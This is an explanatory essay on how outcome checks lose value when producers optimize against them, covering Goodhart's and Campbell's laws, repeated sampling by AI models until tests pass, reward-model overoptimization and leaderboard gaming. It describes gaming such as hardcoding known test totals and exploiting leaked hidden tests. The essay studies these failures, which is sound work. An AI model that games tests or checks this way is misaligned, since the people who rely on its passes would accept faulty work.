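# How outcome checks degrade when the producer optimizes against them

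## What an outcome check is and why people without the skill rely on it

An outcome check judges work by its results, without examining how someone produced it. A ministry may judge schools by examination scores, and a company may accept software from a contractor or an AI coding agent because it passes a set of tests. Such checks take little effort, and the person deciding doesn't have to understand the work. But they stop being reliable signs of good work, sometimes slowly and sometimes at once, when whoever does the work aims at the check itself. Economists and social scientists have described this effect since the 1970s, usually under the name Goodhart's law. Researchers in AI safety began studying it later, because an AI system can optimize very strongly for a measured target.

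### Ten old invoices

A bookkeeper who cannot code pays a programmer to write a program that turns orders into invoices. To decide whether to accept it, she runs ten of last year's orders through it and compares the totals with the invoices the firm sent. All ten match to the cent, so she accepts the program.

The programmer is the producer, meaning the person, organization or AI system that does the work and wants the other side to accept it. The bookkeeper is the checker, who decides whether to accept it, and she is a non-expert checker because she could not have written the program. She cares whether the program will correctly handle next year's thousands of invoices, including credit notes and customers with odd discounts. She cannot observe those yet, so she counts the old invoices that match. That count is her proxy, the measurable thing a check records in place of the goal.

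The proxy can be wrong in either direction. Suppose none of the ten orders included goods at a reduced tax rate, and the programmer forgot that reduced rates exist. The faulty program will pass the check, which is a false pass. Or suppose last year's clerk added up one of the ten invoices wrongly and nobody noticed. A correct program will produce a total that differs from the one on file, and the bookkeeper will reject good work, which is a false fail.

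A programmer who has seen the ten invoices could also write a program that recognizes those ten orders and prints stored totals. This is a gamed result, a false pass caused by the producer's effort to satisfy the check rather than by chance. The bookkeeper would see ten matches out of ten, as with a sound program or the one with the forgotten tax rate. Optimization pressure on the check is how hard, and by what means, the producer works to raise the proxy. Storing the totals is a crude form of this pressure. Trying version after version until all ten match is a milder form that need not involve bad faith.

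### How a novice can check an expert

It is a little surprising that the bookkeeper can check anything here. Plato's Socrates wondered whether a man could tell a real doctor from an impostor. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) posed a modern version of the puzzle, in which a layperson faces two experts who disagree and doesn't trust her own opinions in their field enough to decide between them. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence she might use (the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records) and thought that track records might be the best. But to count an expert's past successes, she has to know which past answers were right, and those answers are in the field she can't judge.

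Goldman argues that whether a layperson can check a statement depends on her position, which can change. In the year 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there can look up and see. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions before a layperson can check them, and they repeatedly come true, the layperson can infer that the predictor has some way of knowing that the layperson lacks. She doesn't need to learn any astronomy to do this. Repairs can be checked in the same way. Someone who can't say what is wrong with an air-conditioning system can still watch an expert treat it and see that it runs again. Luck is an unlikely explanation for repeated success because such questions have so many possible answers. For example, a doctor who picks one medicine from tens of thousands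 is unlikely to find the cure by guessing.

The bookkeeper's check has this structure. She can't tell which code will compute an invoice correctly, but as a bookkeeper she can judge whether the total should be 412.60.

An outcome check that rules out luck can still be gamed. The eclipse example makes such checks look safer than they are, because no astronomer can move the moon. A mechanic, by contrast, can disconnect a warning light and leave the engine as it was. Goldman's inference also requires that the answer was out of the layperson's reach when the expert gave it, but the bookkeeper's ten totals were already in the firm's files while the programmer worked. If the programmer had those files, producing the totals took no expertise. Goldman does warn of a similar danger in a footnote drawing on Scott Brewer's work on expert testimony, which says that an expert's demeanor is an especially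 poor guide where there is a lucrative market for demeanor, but his discussion of track records contains no matching warning.

So the bookkeeper is assuming, probably without having put it into words, that this program is like the ones for which passing was a good sign. She trusts matching totals because of her experience with people who were trying to get invoices right. If, for example, 90% of sound programs and 5% of unsound ones pass her check, and she meets both kinds equally often, about 95% of the programs that pass are sound. If the producers of unsound programs then learn the ten totals, so that 90% of theirs pass too, only 50% of the programs that pass are sound. That is the same share as before she checked, although she is using the same ten invoices in the same way. Goldman applies the same reasoning to agreement among experts: a second expert's agreement adds nothing if it is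 just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of how this assumption fails comes from monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart's first-person account, describes how central banks began setting targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each country tended to choose the one that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of that, but in most countries the breakdown seemed worst for the measure the authorities had chosen.

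Goodhart spoke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year. His paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), dealt with Britain's unhappy experience of the system its authorities had introduced in 1971. He proposed as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He said he meant it as a joke, and he based it on limited observation without deeper analysis. *Goodhart's law* adds a point that later retellings mostly drop: authorities who have set a target want to show that they met it, and may hold back when they notice manipulation. The bookkeeper could do the same, because she chose the programmer and would like the project to have worked.

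The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on evaluating social programs, wrote in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to falsify it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it was supposed to track. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Under pressure to raise it, some departments failed to record complaints, or delayed recording them until they had solved the case, which made the rate misleading. The pressure also corrupted the judicial process, because burglars caught in the act could earn lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some they had not committed. Campbell took this evidence seriously, though he called it predominantly anecdotal. He saw the same pattern in achievement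 tests once scores become the goal of teaching.

Campbell also compared Chicago's vote count with its census. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power. Nobody had used the census for much until recently, so nobody had worked to corrupt it.

The two laws therefore describe different damage. Goodhart's law describes a loss of information, in which a regularity collapses and ten matching invoices stop being a sign of a good program. Campbell's second clause adds that the activity itself gets worse. A programmer who spends a week making ten old invoices come out right, and no time on the tax rules, may deliver a worse program than if the bookkeeper had never announced a check. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) credits both men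 with noticing the problem independently, Campbell first. The 1976 wording of Campbell's law is later than Goodhart's, but versions of the law go back to 1969.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the audit of British universities, and restates Keith Hoskin, who had put it in similar words the year before. Her version spreads easily because it leaves out the central banks and the statistics. It also leaves out Goodhart's "tend to", which makes it too strong if read literally, since many targets still carry some information.

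In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a statistician who fits a prediction formula to records from people who had no reason to manipulate them, then applies it to people who know the formula and want a high score. In the simplest case, the formula gives some trait a weight *b*, and a person can inflate the recorded trait by an amount *a* at a cost of *ca*²/2. Inflating the trait raises the predicted score by *ba*, so the person's best choice is *a* = *b*/*c*, and every prediction is too high by *b*²/*c*. Doubling the weight quadruples the error, and so does dividing *c* by four.

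In the model, a statistician who knows *c*, which measures how hard manipulation is, can work out the inflation in advance and subtract it. Nobody then gains from manipulation, although people still put effort into it. The bookkeeper cannot make this correction because she doesn't know that storing ten totals in a program is very easy.

### Four ways the link breaks

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that older statements of the law conflate. In its model, a regulator, who corresponds to the checker, cannot observe her goal *G*, so she accepts whatever scores above a threshold on a metric *M* that she can observe.

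Regressional Goodhart affects every inexact metric. If *M* is *G* plus random noise, choosing high scores also chooses high noise. When quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width, something that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. If the bookkeeper tries several programs and keeps the one with the most matches, part of its lead is luck in which ten invoices she drew. This effect is the easiest to allow for, since anyone who knows how noisy the score is can discount it.

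In the extremal variant, selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between *M* and *G* no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can withstand, so its highest readings relate to storm damage differently from its ordinary ones. A programmer who adds special rules until all ten totals match ends up with a program made mostly of special rules, and matching totals were never a good sign that such a program works.

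Causal Goodhart comes from the checker's own intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who uses wind measurements to site windmills and builds so many that they change the wind. The bookkeeper does something similar if she tidies the layout of the ten old orders so that the trial runs smoothly. More totals match, but the program is no better at handling customers' real orders.

The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals. That agent may exploit a metric the checker was going to use anyway, or the checker may create the motive by attaching a reward to the metric. In one story, possibly a legend, colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. A programmer whose fee depends on matching ten totals, and who stores those totals in the program instead of calculating them, is another example.

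*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell first discussed. The objection about the regressional effect may be weaker than it looks. Central banks picked the money measure with the most stable past record, and the best of several records is usually partly due to luck. Some of the collapse Goodhart saw could therefore have happened even if no bank or borrower had changed its behavior.

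In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often very large gaps between metric and goal turn up (the tail of the gap's distribution). Pressing harder for matches merely wastes effort if the worst a passing program can do is misplace a few cents, but it can lead the bookkeeper to a program that bills a customer a hundred times over if a few such programs also pass.

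She can allow for luck, and she can leave the old orders as they are, without tidying them. Stored totals are harder to deal with because they produce the same ten matches as honest work. Can someone who cannot read the code tell a gamed pass from a real one? What changes if she redesigns the check, for instance by choosing different invoices, keeping them from the programmer, limiting the number of attempts, or holding back part of the fee until the program has been in use for a year?

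## How repeated tries make a pass less informative

Repeated tries make a pass on the bookkeeper's check less informative, even if the programmer never sees the ten invoices. Suppose half of the programmers the bookkeeper might hire can do the job and always pass. The other half can't, but each of their faulty programs has a 5% chance of matching all ten totals. If 200 programmers get one try each, the 100 capable ones pass, and so do about 5 of the others. A program that passes therefore has about a 95% chance of being good.

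If programmers who fail can submit new versions, up to 20 tries in all, an incapable programmer fails every time with probability 0.95^20, or 36%, so 64% of them get through. The bookkeeper sees 164 passes from the same 200 programmers, and 100 of those, or 61%, come from good work. With unlimited tries, everyone eventually passes, so when she sees a pass, her estimate stays at the 50% she started with.

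| Tries allowed | Incapable programmers who pass | Passes that are good work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 61% |
| 50 | 92% | 52% |

A producer who gets enough tries can pass a check by luck, without cheating. Goldman's argument that luck can't explain success assumed that the expert gets few guesses. A doctor who can try every medicine on the shelf will eventually find the cure, even if she knows nothing about the disease.

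To allow 20 tries and keep her 95%, the bookkeeper would need a check that a faulty program passes only about 0.26% of the time, roughly a twentieth of the original 5%. She would also need to know how many tries there were, and usually she doesn't, because the programmer makes them at home. Knowing the number would help her a good deal. If capable programmers pass any given try half the time, the chance of good work is 91% when the first pass comes on the first try and 43% when it comes on the fifth.

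The arithmetic holds only if the tries are independent. A programmer who has never heard of reduced tax rates will make the same mistake in every version, so 20 tries may be little better than one.

### AI systems that sample until the tests pass

A language model's repeated tries are closer to fresh draws than a person's are. The model's output is partly random, so a second request for the same program usually produces a different one, often for a few cents. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested some researchers' hope that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the tests. The study used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with rather few tests. It treated the original tests as the check and the tests from extended versions of both collections, which add many more,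 as the truth.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. In a task that asked for the positive numbers in a list, one program turned decimals into whole numbers and passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Some passing programs are wrong, so retrying can only help a weak model so much. If a strong model's first try is right more often than the weak model's passing programs are, the weak model can't catch up however many programs it writes.

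Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the limit exactly. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *t* the chance that the check accepts a right attempt, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is then both right and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the system makes *N* attempts and hands in one of the accepted ones at random, it hands in a right answer with probability

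(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor is the share of accepted attempts that are right, which does not change with *N*. The second is the chance that the check accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and the check accepts all right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The success rate rises from 20% with one attempt to 62% with five and 78% with ten, but never exceeds 83%. Only a check with *f* = 0, such as a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof, has no such limit.

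On a single task, the share of good work among passes stays the same however many attempts the system makes. But across tasks, Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, and the remaining tasks are mostly ones it can't do, where any pass is probably false. The calculation is the same as the bookkeeper's, with easy and hard tasks in place of capable and incapable programmers.

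Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce both a passing and a failing answer, then asked human experts to judge a sample of the passing answers. The experts found 28% of these answers wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Two AI judges reviewing the same kind of answers also found a rise but underestimated it, putting the share of wrong answers at 24% and 13% for five to eight attempts.

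How many attempts are worth making depends on how harmful a false pass is. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted various penalties for a wrong program that passed. When the penalty was 4, all four models they compared did best with five attempts or fewer, even though the attempts carried no penalty. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. The results differed a lot between models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. For some models, such as Code Llama, false passes built up slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

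Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in that study, but better models don't make the tests any better. In data that includes some of the same models, Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weak models produce more false passes, because that finding is about the share of passes that are wrong, while Iyengar's percentages are the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%. With Iyengar's acceptance rates, about 12% of the weak model's passes are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's passes are still more trustworthy because it makes so few mistakes, even though the tests miss a much larger share of them.

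Adding more checkers helps less when their mistakes overlap. Iyengar studied eight AI judges that had assessed answers to a set of competition mathematics problems, and a third of the wrong answers had each passed at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine judgments improved final accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points.

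Retrying also affects training. *FUSE* (2026) notes that several training methods now use repeated sampling followed by an imperfect check. These methods train the model to imitate any false passes. Rao and colleagues trained one small model on answers picked from 2 attempts per problem and then on answers picked from 16. Picking from 16 gave about three times as many training examples (16,241 against 5,246) but a slightly lower average score on five mathematics benchmarks (20.7 against 21.7).

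### When the check gives a score

Many checks give a score instead of a pass or fail. With these checks, the equivalent of retrying is to make many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-*n* when an AI system does it.

The score is *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the real quality of the work and *ξ* is the measurement error. How well the score tracks quality at the top of the ranking depends on the distribution of *ξ*. If the errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that a very high score still requires real quality, and stricter selection keeps yielding better work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers still shrinks to zero in this case, though extremely slowly.

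Heavy-tailed errors, in which enormous values are rare but not negligible, behave differently. Suppose the bookkeeper tries out many programs and ranks them by the hours each one saves her in a trial. If her timing is off by a few minutes either way, the top program is very probably a good one. But if she occasionally forgets to start the clock, the program she is testing will seem to save more time than any real program could. This will rarely matter with five candidates, but with five hundred, the winner is almost certainly a program she forgot to time, which could be any of them, good or bad.

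El-Mhamdi and Hoang work this out for a goal with a fixed maximum and errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the chosen candidates first rises, then drops sharply, and finally returns to the average of all candidates. Along the way, the correlation among the top scorers turns negative, so a higher score goes with slightly worse work. Even a high overall correlation between score and quality gives little protection. By their rule of thumb, at a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top half can already be harmful. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

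In that model, selecting the top scorer may do the bookkeeper no more good than picking at random, but it can't leave her worse off. It can do that only if the errors depend on the quality of the work, as they often do. A program that skips discounts and tax rules gets through the orders faster than any program that applies them, so it saves the most hours in the trial, and then she spends weeks making corrections. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in such cases the expected quality of the top scorers can fall without limit, provided that extreme errors are most common in the worst work. This can happen even when the errors average zero and are equally spread at every level of quality.

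In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that errors are independent of quality and sorted the possible outcomes by what happens as selection on the score gets stricter.

| Outcome | Score and quality among the top scorers | Quality of the top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Still correlated | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Correlation fades to zero | Rises to its maximum anyway |
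| Weak | No condition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Falls to its minimum |

"Strong" has a stricter meaning here than in the earlier paper, where a negative correlation was enough. When quality and error both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error does, the outcome is benign even if the two are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with a strong outcome, in which errors are heavy-tailed and large errors go with bad work. Oddly, quality falls faster in this case when the tail is somewhat thinner. Predicting how much harm selection will do therefore requires knowing both how heavy the tail is and whether the large errors fall on the bad work, and the bookkeeper can't observe the latter.

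### Measured curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of the effect. A reward model is an AI model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its score to improve chatbots. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in their place. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

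The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues plotted it against *d*, the square root of a standard measure (the KL divergence) of how far the optimized system's answers have moved from those of the original system. For best-of-*n* the gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

and for reinforcement learning, in which training changes the model itself to earn more reward, it followed

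*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

In both formulas, *α* stands for the early gain and *β* for the rate at which the proxy's faults reduce it. Under the first formula, quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more training data generally led to higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimization against the proxy, but it did not overoptimize more.

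Best-of-*n* applies gentle pressure because the KL divergence, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, grows very slowly. A thousand candidates give *d* = 2.4, and 60,000 give only 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it still fitted when they tested it at 60,000. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model produced by the last step, so the system can move much further from its starting point. Reinforcement learning also needed more distance than best-of-*n*, both to improve and to overshoot.

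Gao and colleagues showed that if the proxy's errors were bell-curve noise unrelated to quality, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, so such noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. The errors may instead have had heavier tails or depended on the answers. The experiment doesn't show how often real people's judgments would decline in the same way, because the gold standard was itself a model.

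Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer an explanation for questions with definite right answers. They treat best-of-*n* as a race between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of answer get scores that follow bell curves, and right answers score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out. In a comparison of one right and one wrong answer, the right one usually wins. Among thousands of answers the very top score comes from the more spread-out group, so the system ends up choosing a wrong answer almost every time. The two sides draw level at around

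*n*\* = exp[(*μ*c − *μ*w)² / 2(*σ*w − *σ*c)²],

where *μ* is the average score and *σ* the spread for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If right answers lead by one point on average and the spreads are 1 and 1.5, the turn comes at about 7 candidates. If the spreads are 1 and 1.25, it comes at about 3,000. The formula gives a rough scale, not the exact best number of candidates, but it does show how a check that works well on a handful of candidates can fail on a large pool. It also shows that thin tails are safe only as long as bad work doesn't get more erratic scores than good work.

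### How a hidden test leaks

If the bookkeeper keeps her ten invoices secret to prevent this, she still reveals something about them each time she tells the programmer how many totals a new version matched. The programmer changes how the program rounds discounts, hears "nine" instead of "eight", and keeps the change. After enough rounds, the program fits invoices that the programmer has never seen.

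*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much repeated checks can inflate a test score even when the analyst works honestly. In its experiment, each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin flip, so no method could truly predict the labels more than 50% of the time. Half of the data served as a training set and the other half as a hidden test. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed related to the label in the training half, used the hidden half to confirm each one, and combined the 500 best into a prediction rule. The rule was over 63% accurate on the hidden half but did no better than guessing on fresh data. Each confirmation had revealed a little about the hidden labels, and the rule combined hundreds of them.

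Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied the same problem in machine learning competitions, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. If someone fixes all *k* submissions in advance, the largest error among the scores grows only with √(log(*k*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of test cases. The error can grow much faster when each submission can depend on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on questions with two possible answers that requires no knowledge of the subject. A team submits many lists of random guesses, keeps the lists that score better than half, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The vote combines the lists' small advantages, so the team's apparent advantage over guessing grows with √(*k*/*n*), although its real advantage is zero.

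Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team learns nothing from small lucky changes. The error grows at most with the cube root of (log *k*)/*n*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the error tenfold under ordinary score reporting, but raises the Ladder's bound by only about a quarter. Dwork and colleagues propose a related method, which confirms a result when the training set and the hidden set agree, and adds random noise to its answer when they don't. It can answer an enormous number of questions, but the hidden set is used up after a limited number in which the analyst has overfitted.

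A producer can also exploit a hidden test by choosing which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. In the paper's simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points.

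Some of that gain may be real, since one version can be better than another. Luck alone would put the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions about two standard errors above its true level, which is a small gap once thousands of people have voted. The larger part probably comes from finding the version that best suits the people who vote on that site, and other users may want something else. The companies could also train on data they received from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, so they had a stake in the result. The researchers asked the organizers to publish every score and cap the number of private versions.

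### Why some famous tests held up

By this reasoning, the best-known tests in machine learning should have become uninformative long ago. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has a test set of 50,000 images. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers have reported hundreds of results on it. Many of those researchers tuned their models using those same scores.

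Researchers who built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a similar collection of small pictures, found much less damage than the theory allows. Accuracy fell by 11–14% on the new ImageNet images and by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 images, but most of the fall seems to have come from differences between the old and new pictures, and the ranking of the models hardly changed (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, 2026). Another group took the entries from about a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests, and rescored them on fresh data of the same kind. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). In the one Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt analyzed, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, the public scores differed from the private ones by no more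 than chance would explain.

Fregonara and colleagues deliberately tuned models on the test set to measure the effect. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, choosing among 30 combinations of settings, such as how fast the model learns, using either a separate validation set or the test set. Choosing on the test set gave a real advantage, but it was usually smaller than the normal variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10, it made no difference in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which looked at tuning on validation data, likewise found no harm in about 60% of runs.

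Several things may explain this. Models trained for the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tries. ImageNet also has many categories, and theory suggests that this makes its hidden answers harder to work out from a score. Blum and Hardt add that researchers often care only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best. Researchers who ignore smaller differences are in effect applying the Ladder's rule themselves.

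Perhaps most important, nearly all of these researchers were trying to build good image classifiers, and they optimized only weakly against the test. Choosing among 30 sensible settings leaves little room to fit the quirks of thousands of test cases. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test data as a sanity check, the models scored between 98.9% and 100% on those same tests. The ImageNet and Kaggle results are therefore reassuring about honest tuning on large tests, but they are much weaker evidence about a producer who searches for weaknesses, or about an AI system that can make thousands of attempts overnight.

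They also give the bookkeeper little reassurance, because her test has only ten cases. For the same number of tries, the error term √(*k*/*n*) is about 70 times larger with ten invoices than with 50,000 images. She is also likely to reveal more than a leaderboard does. If she tells the programmer that the seventh invoice came out 3.20 too low, the programmer can add 3.20 to the program's output and get the hidden total after a single try.

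## How effort moves to what is tested: evidence from schools

A programmer with forty hours for the invoicing program has to divide them between the kinds of order the bookkeeper will check and the kinds she won't. If her ten invoices include no credit notes, an hour spent on credit notes leaves less time for the orders she will check and does nothing to get the program accepted. A programmer might skip them without being dishonest, even on the first attempt. Teachers whose pupils face an exam make the same sort of choice, and decades of school testing have produced a lot of data on what they choose.

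### When the best bonus is no bonus

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they thought teachers paid by scores would give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and teach the narrow skills that standardized exams cover. The usual economic models of incentives favored the supporters, because they assumed a worker with a single task who chooses only how hard to work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the worker several tasks and showed that the opponents could be right.

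Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest example is a contractor working on someone's house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. An hour spent on speed takes the contractor the same effort as an hour spent on detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people don't mind working up to a point, so they will do some work without a bonus. On a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer one use of those hours to another and will divide them as the owner asks. If the owner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, the contractor will put every hour into speed. The owner therefore does best to offer no bonus, even if the finishing date can be measured perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this may be why home remodeling contracts rarely reward punctuality, although delays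 are common and disruptive. Rewards for punctuality are common in commercial construction, where buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality.

In most jobs the two kinds of effort compete only in part. For a producer who isn't bothered by risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus then comes down to

bonus = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂).

Here *B*₁ is the value to the checker of one more hour of tested work, and *B*₂ is the value of one more hour of untested work. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, which comes from the producer's effort costs, is the amount of untested work that each extra hour of tested work displaces. Suppose a tested hour is worth 1, an untested hour is worth 3, and each tested hour displaces half an untested one. The formula gives 1 − 1.5, which is negative, so the checker should offer no bonus.

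The ratio can also be negative. Teaching children to argue from a text is easier when they read fluently, so a bonus for reading scores might also increase the untested teaching. We can't settle the argument about teachers from the theory, because the answer depends on how much the two kinds of lesson compete in real classrooms.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to split the job, so that one teacher could drill basic skills and earn a bonus for them while another taught higher-level thinking on a fixed salary. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, find a different remedy using a model of managers. In their model, firms do best to hire people who care more than the firm does about whatever is hard to measure, and can then offer large bonuses for what is easier to measure. By the same logic, a school that pays for reading scores should look for teachers who would teach writing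 even if nobody examined it. The bookkeeper might look for a programmer who enjoys awkward cases, but she would need a way to recognize one.

### How far the measure points away from the goal

The economist George Baker found a way to quantify the damage. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, presents a version in which the producer puts effort *a*₁ into one activity and *a*₂ into another. Ignoring chance, the true value of the work is *f*·*a* = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, and the measured performance is *g*·*a* = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂. The effort costs the producer ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²), and the checker pays a salary plus *b* for each unit of measured performance.

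The producer raises each activity until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens at *a*₁ = *bg*₁ and *a*₂ = *bg*₂. The effort therefore goes wherever *g* points, whatever *f* may be. Value minus cost comes to *b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²|*g*|², which is largest when *b* = *f*·*g*/|*g*|². If the checker could pay for true value directly, the producer would choose *a* = *f*, and value minus cost would be ½|*f*|². Dividing the best attainable result by this ideal gives

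share = (*f*·*g*)² / (|*f*|²|*g*|²) = cos² *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between *f* and *g*.

In a school where reading and writing matter equally but the exam covers only reading, *f* = (1, 1) and *g* = (1, 0). The angle between them is 45 degrees, and even the best bonus achieves only 50% of the ideal, because teachers teach all of the reading and none of the writing.

Now suppose the first activity is real teaching and the second is pure test drill, which teaches nothing and raises the score five times as much as teaching does for the same effort. Then *f* = (1, 0), *g* = (0.2, 1), and the share is 0.04/1.04, or about 4%. The best bonus is only 0.19 per unit, and at that rate the teacher still puts five times as much effort into drill as into teaching. If the school paid a bonus of 1, the right rate in the reading example, scores would be about five times as high as under the best bonus,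 but the teacher would spend effort worth 0.52 to produce learning worth 0.20, so the school would do better to offer no bonus.

These percentages leave out the displacement in Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, because in Gibbons's version an hour of drill doesn't make an hour of teaching any harder. When the school day has a fixed length, more drill leaves less time for teaching.

The angle has little to do with how well the measure has tracked quality in the past, a point Gibbons credits Baker with clarifying. In his example, a company's earnings and share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, yet a manager who is paid a bonus on earnings may neglect the long run. Similarly, children from well-off homes tend both to learn a lot and to score well. A test can therefore be an excellent guide to who has learned more, largely for reasons outside the teacher's control,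 and still be a bad basis for teachers' pay.

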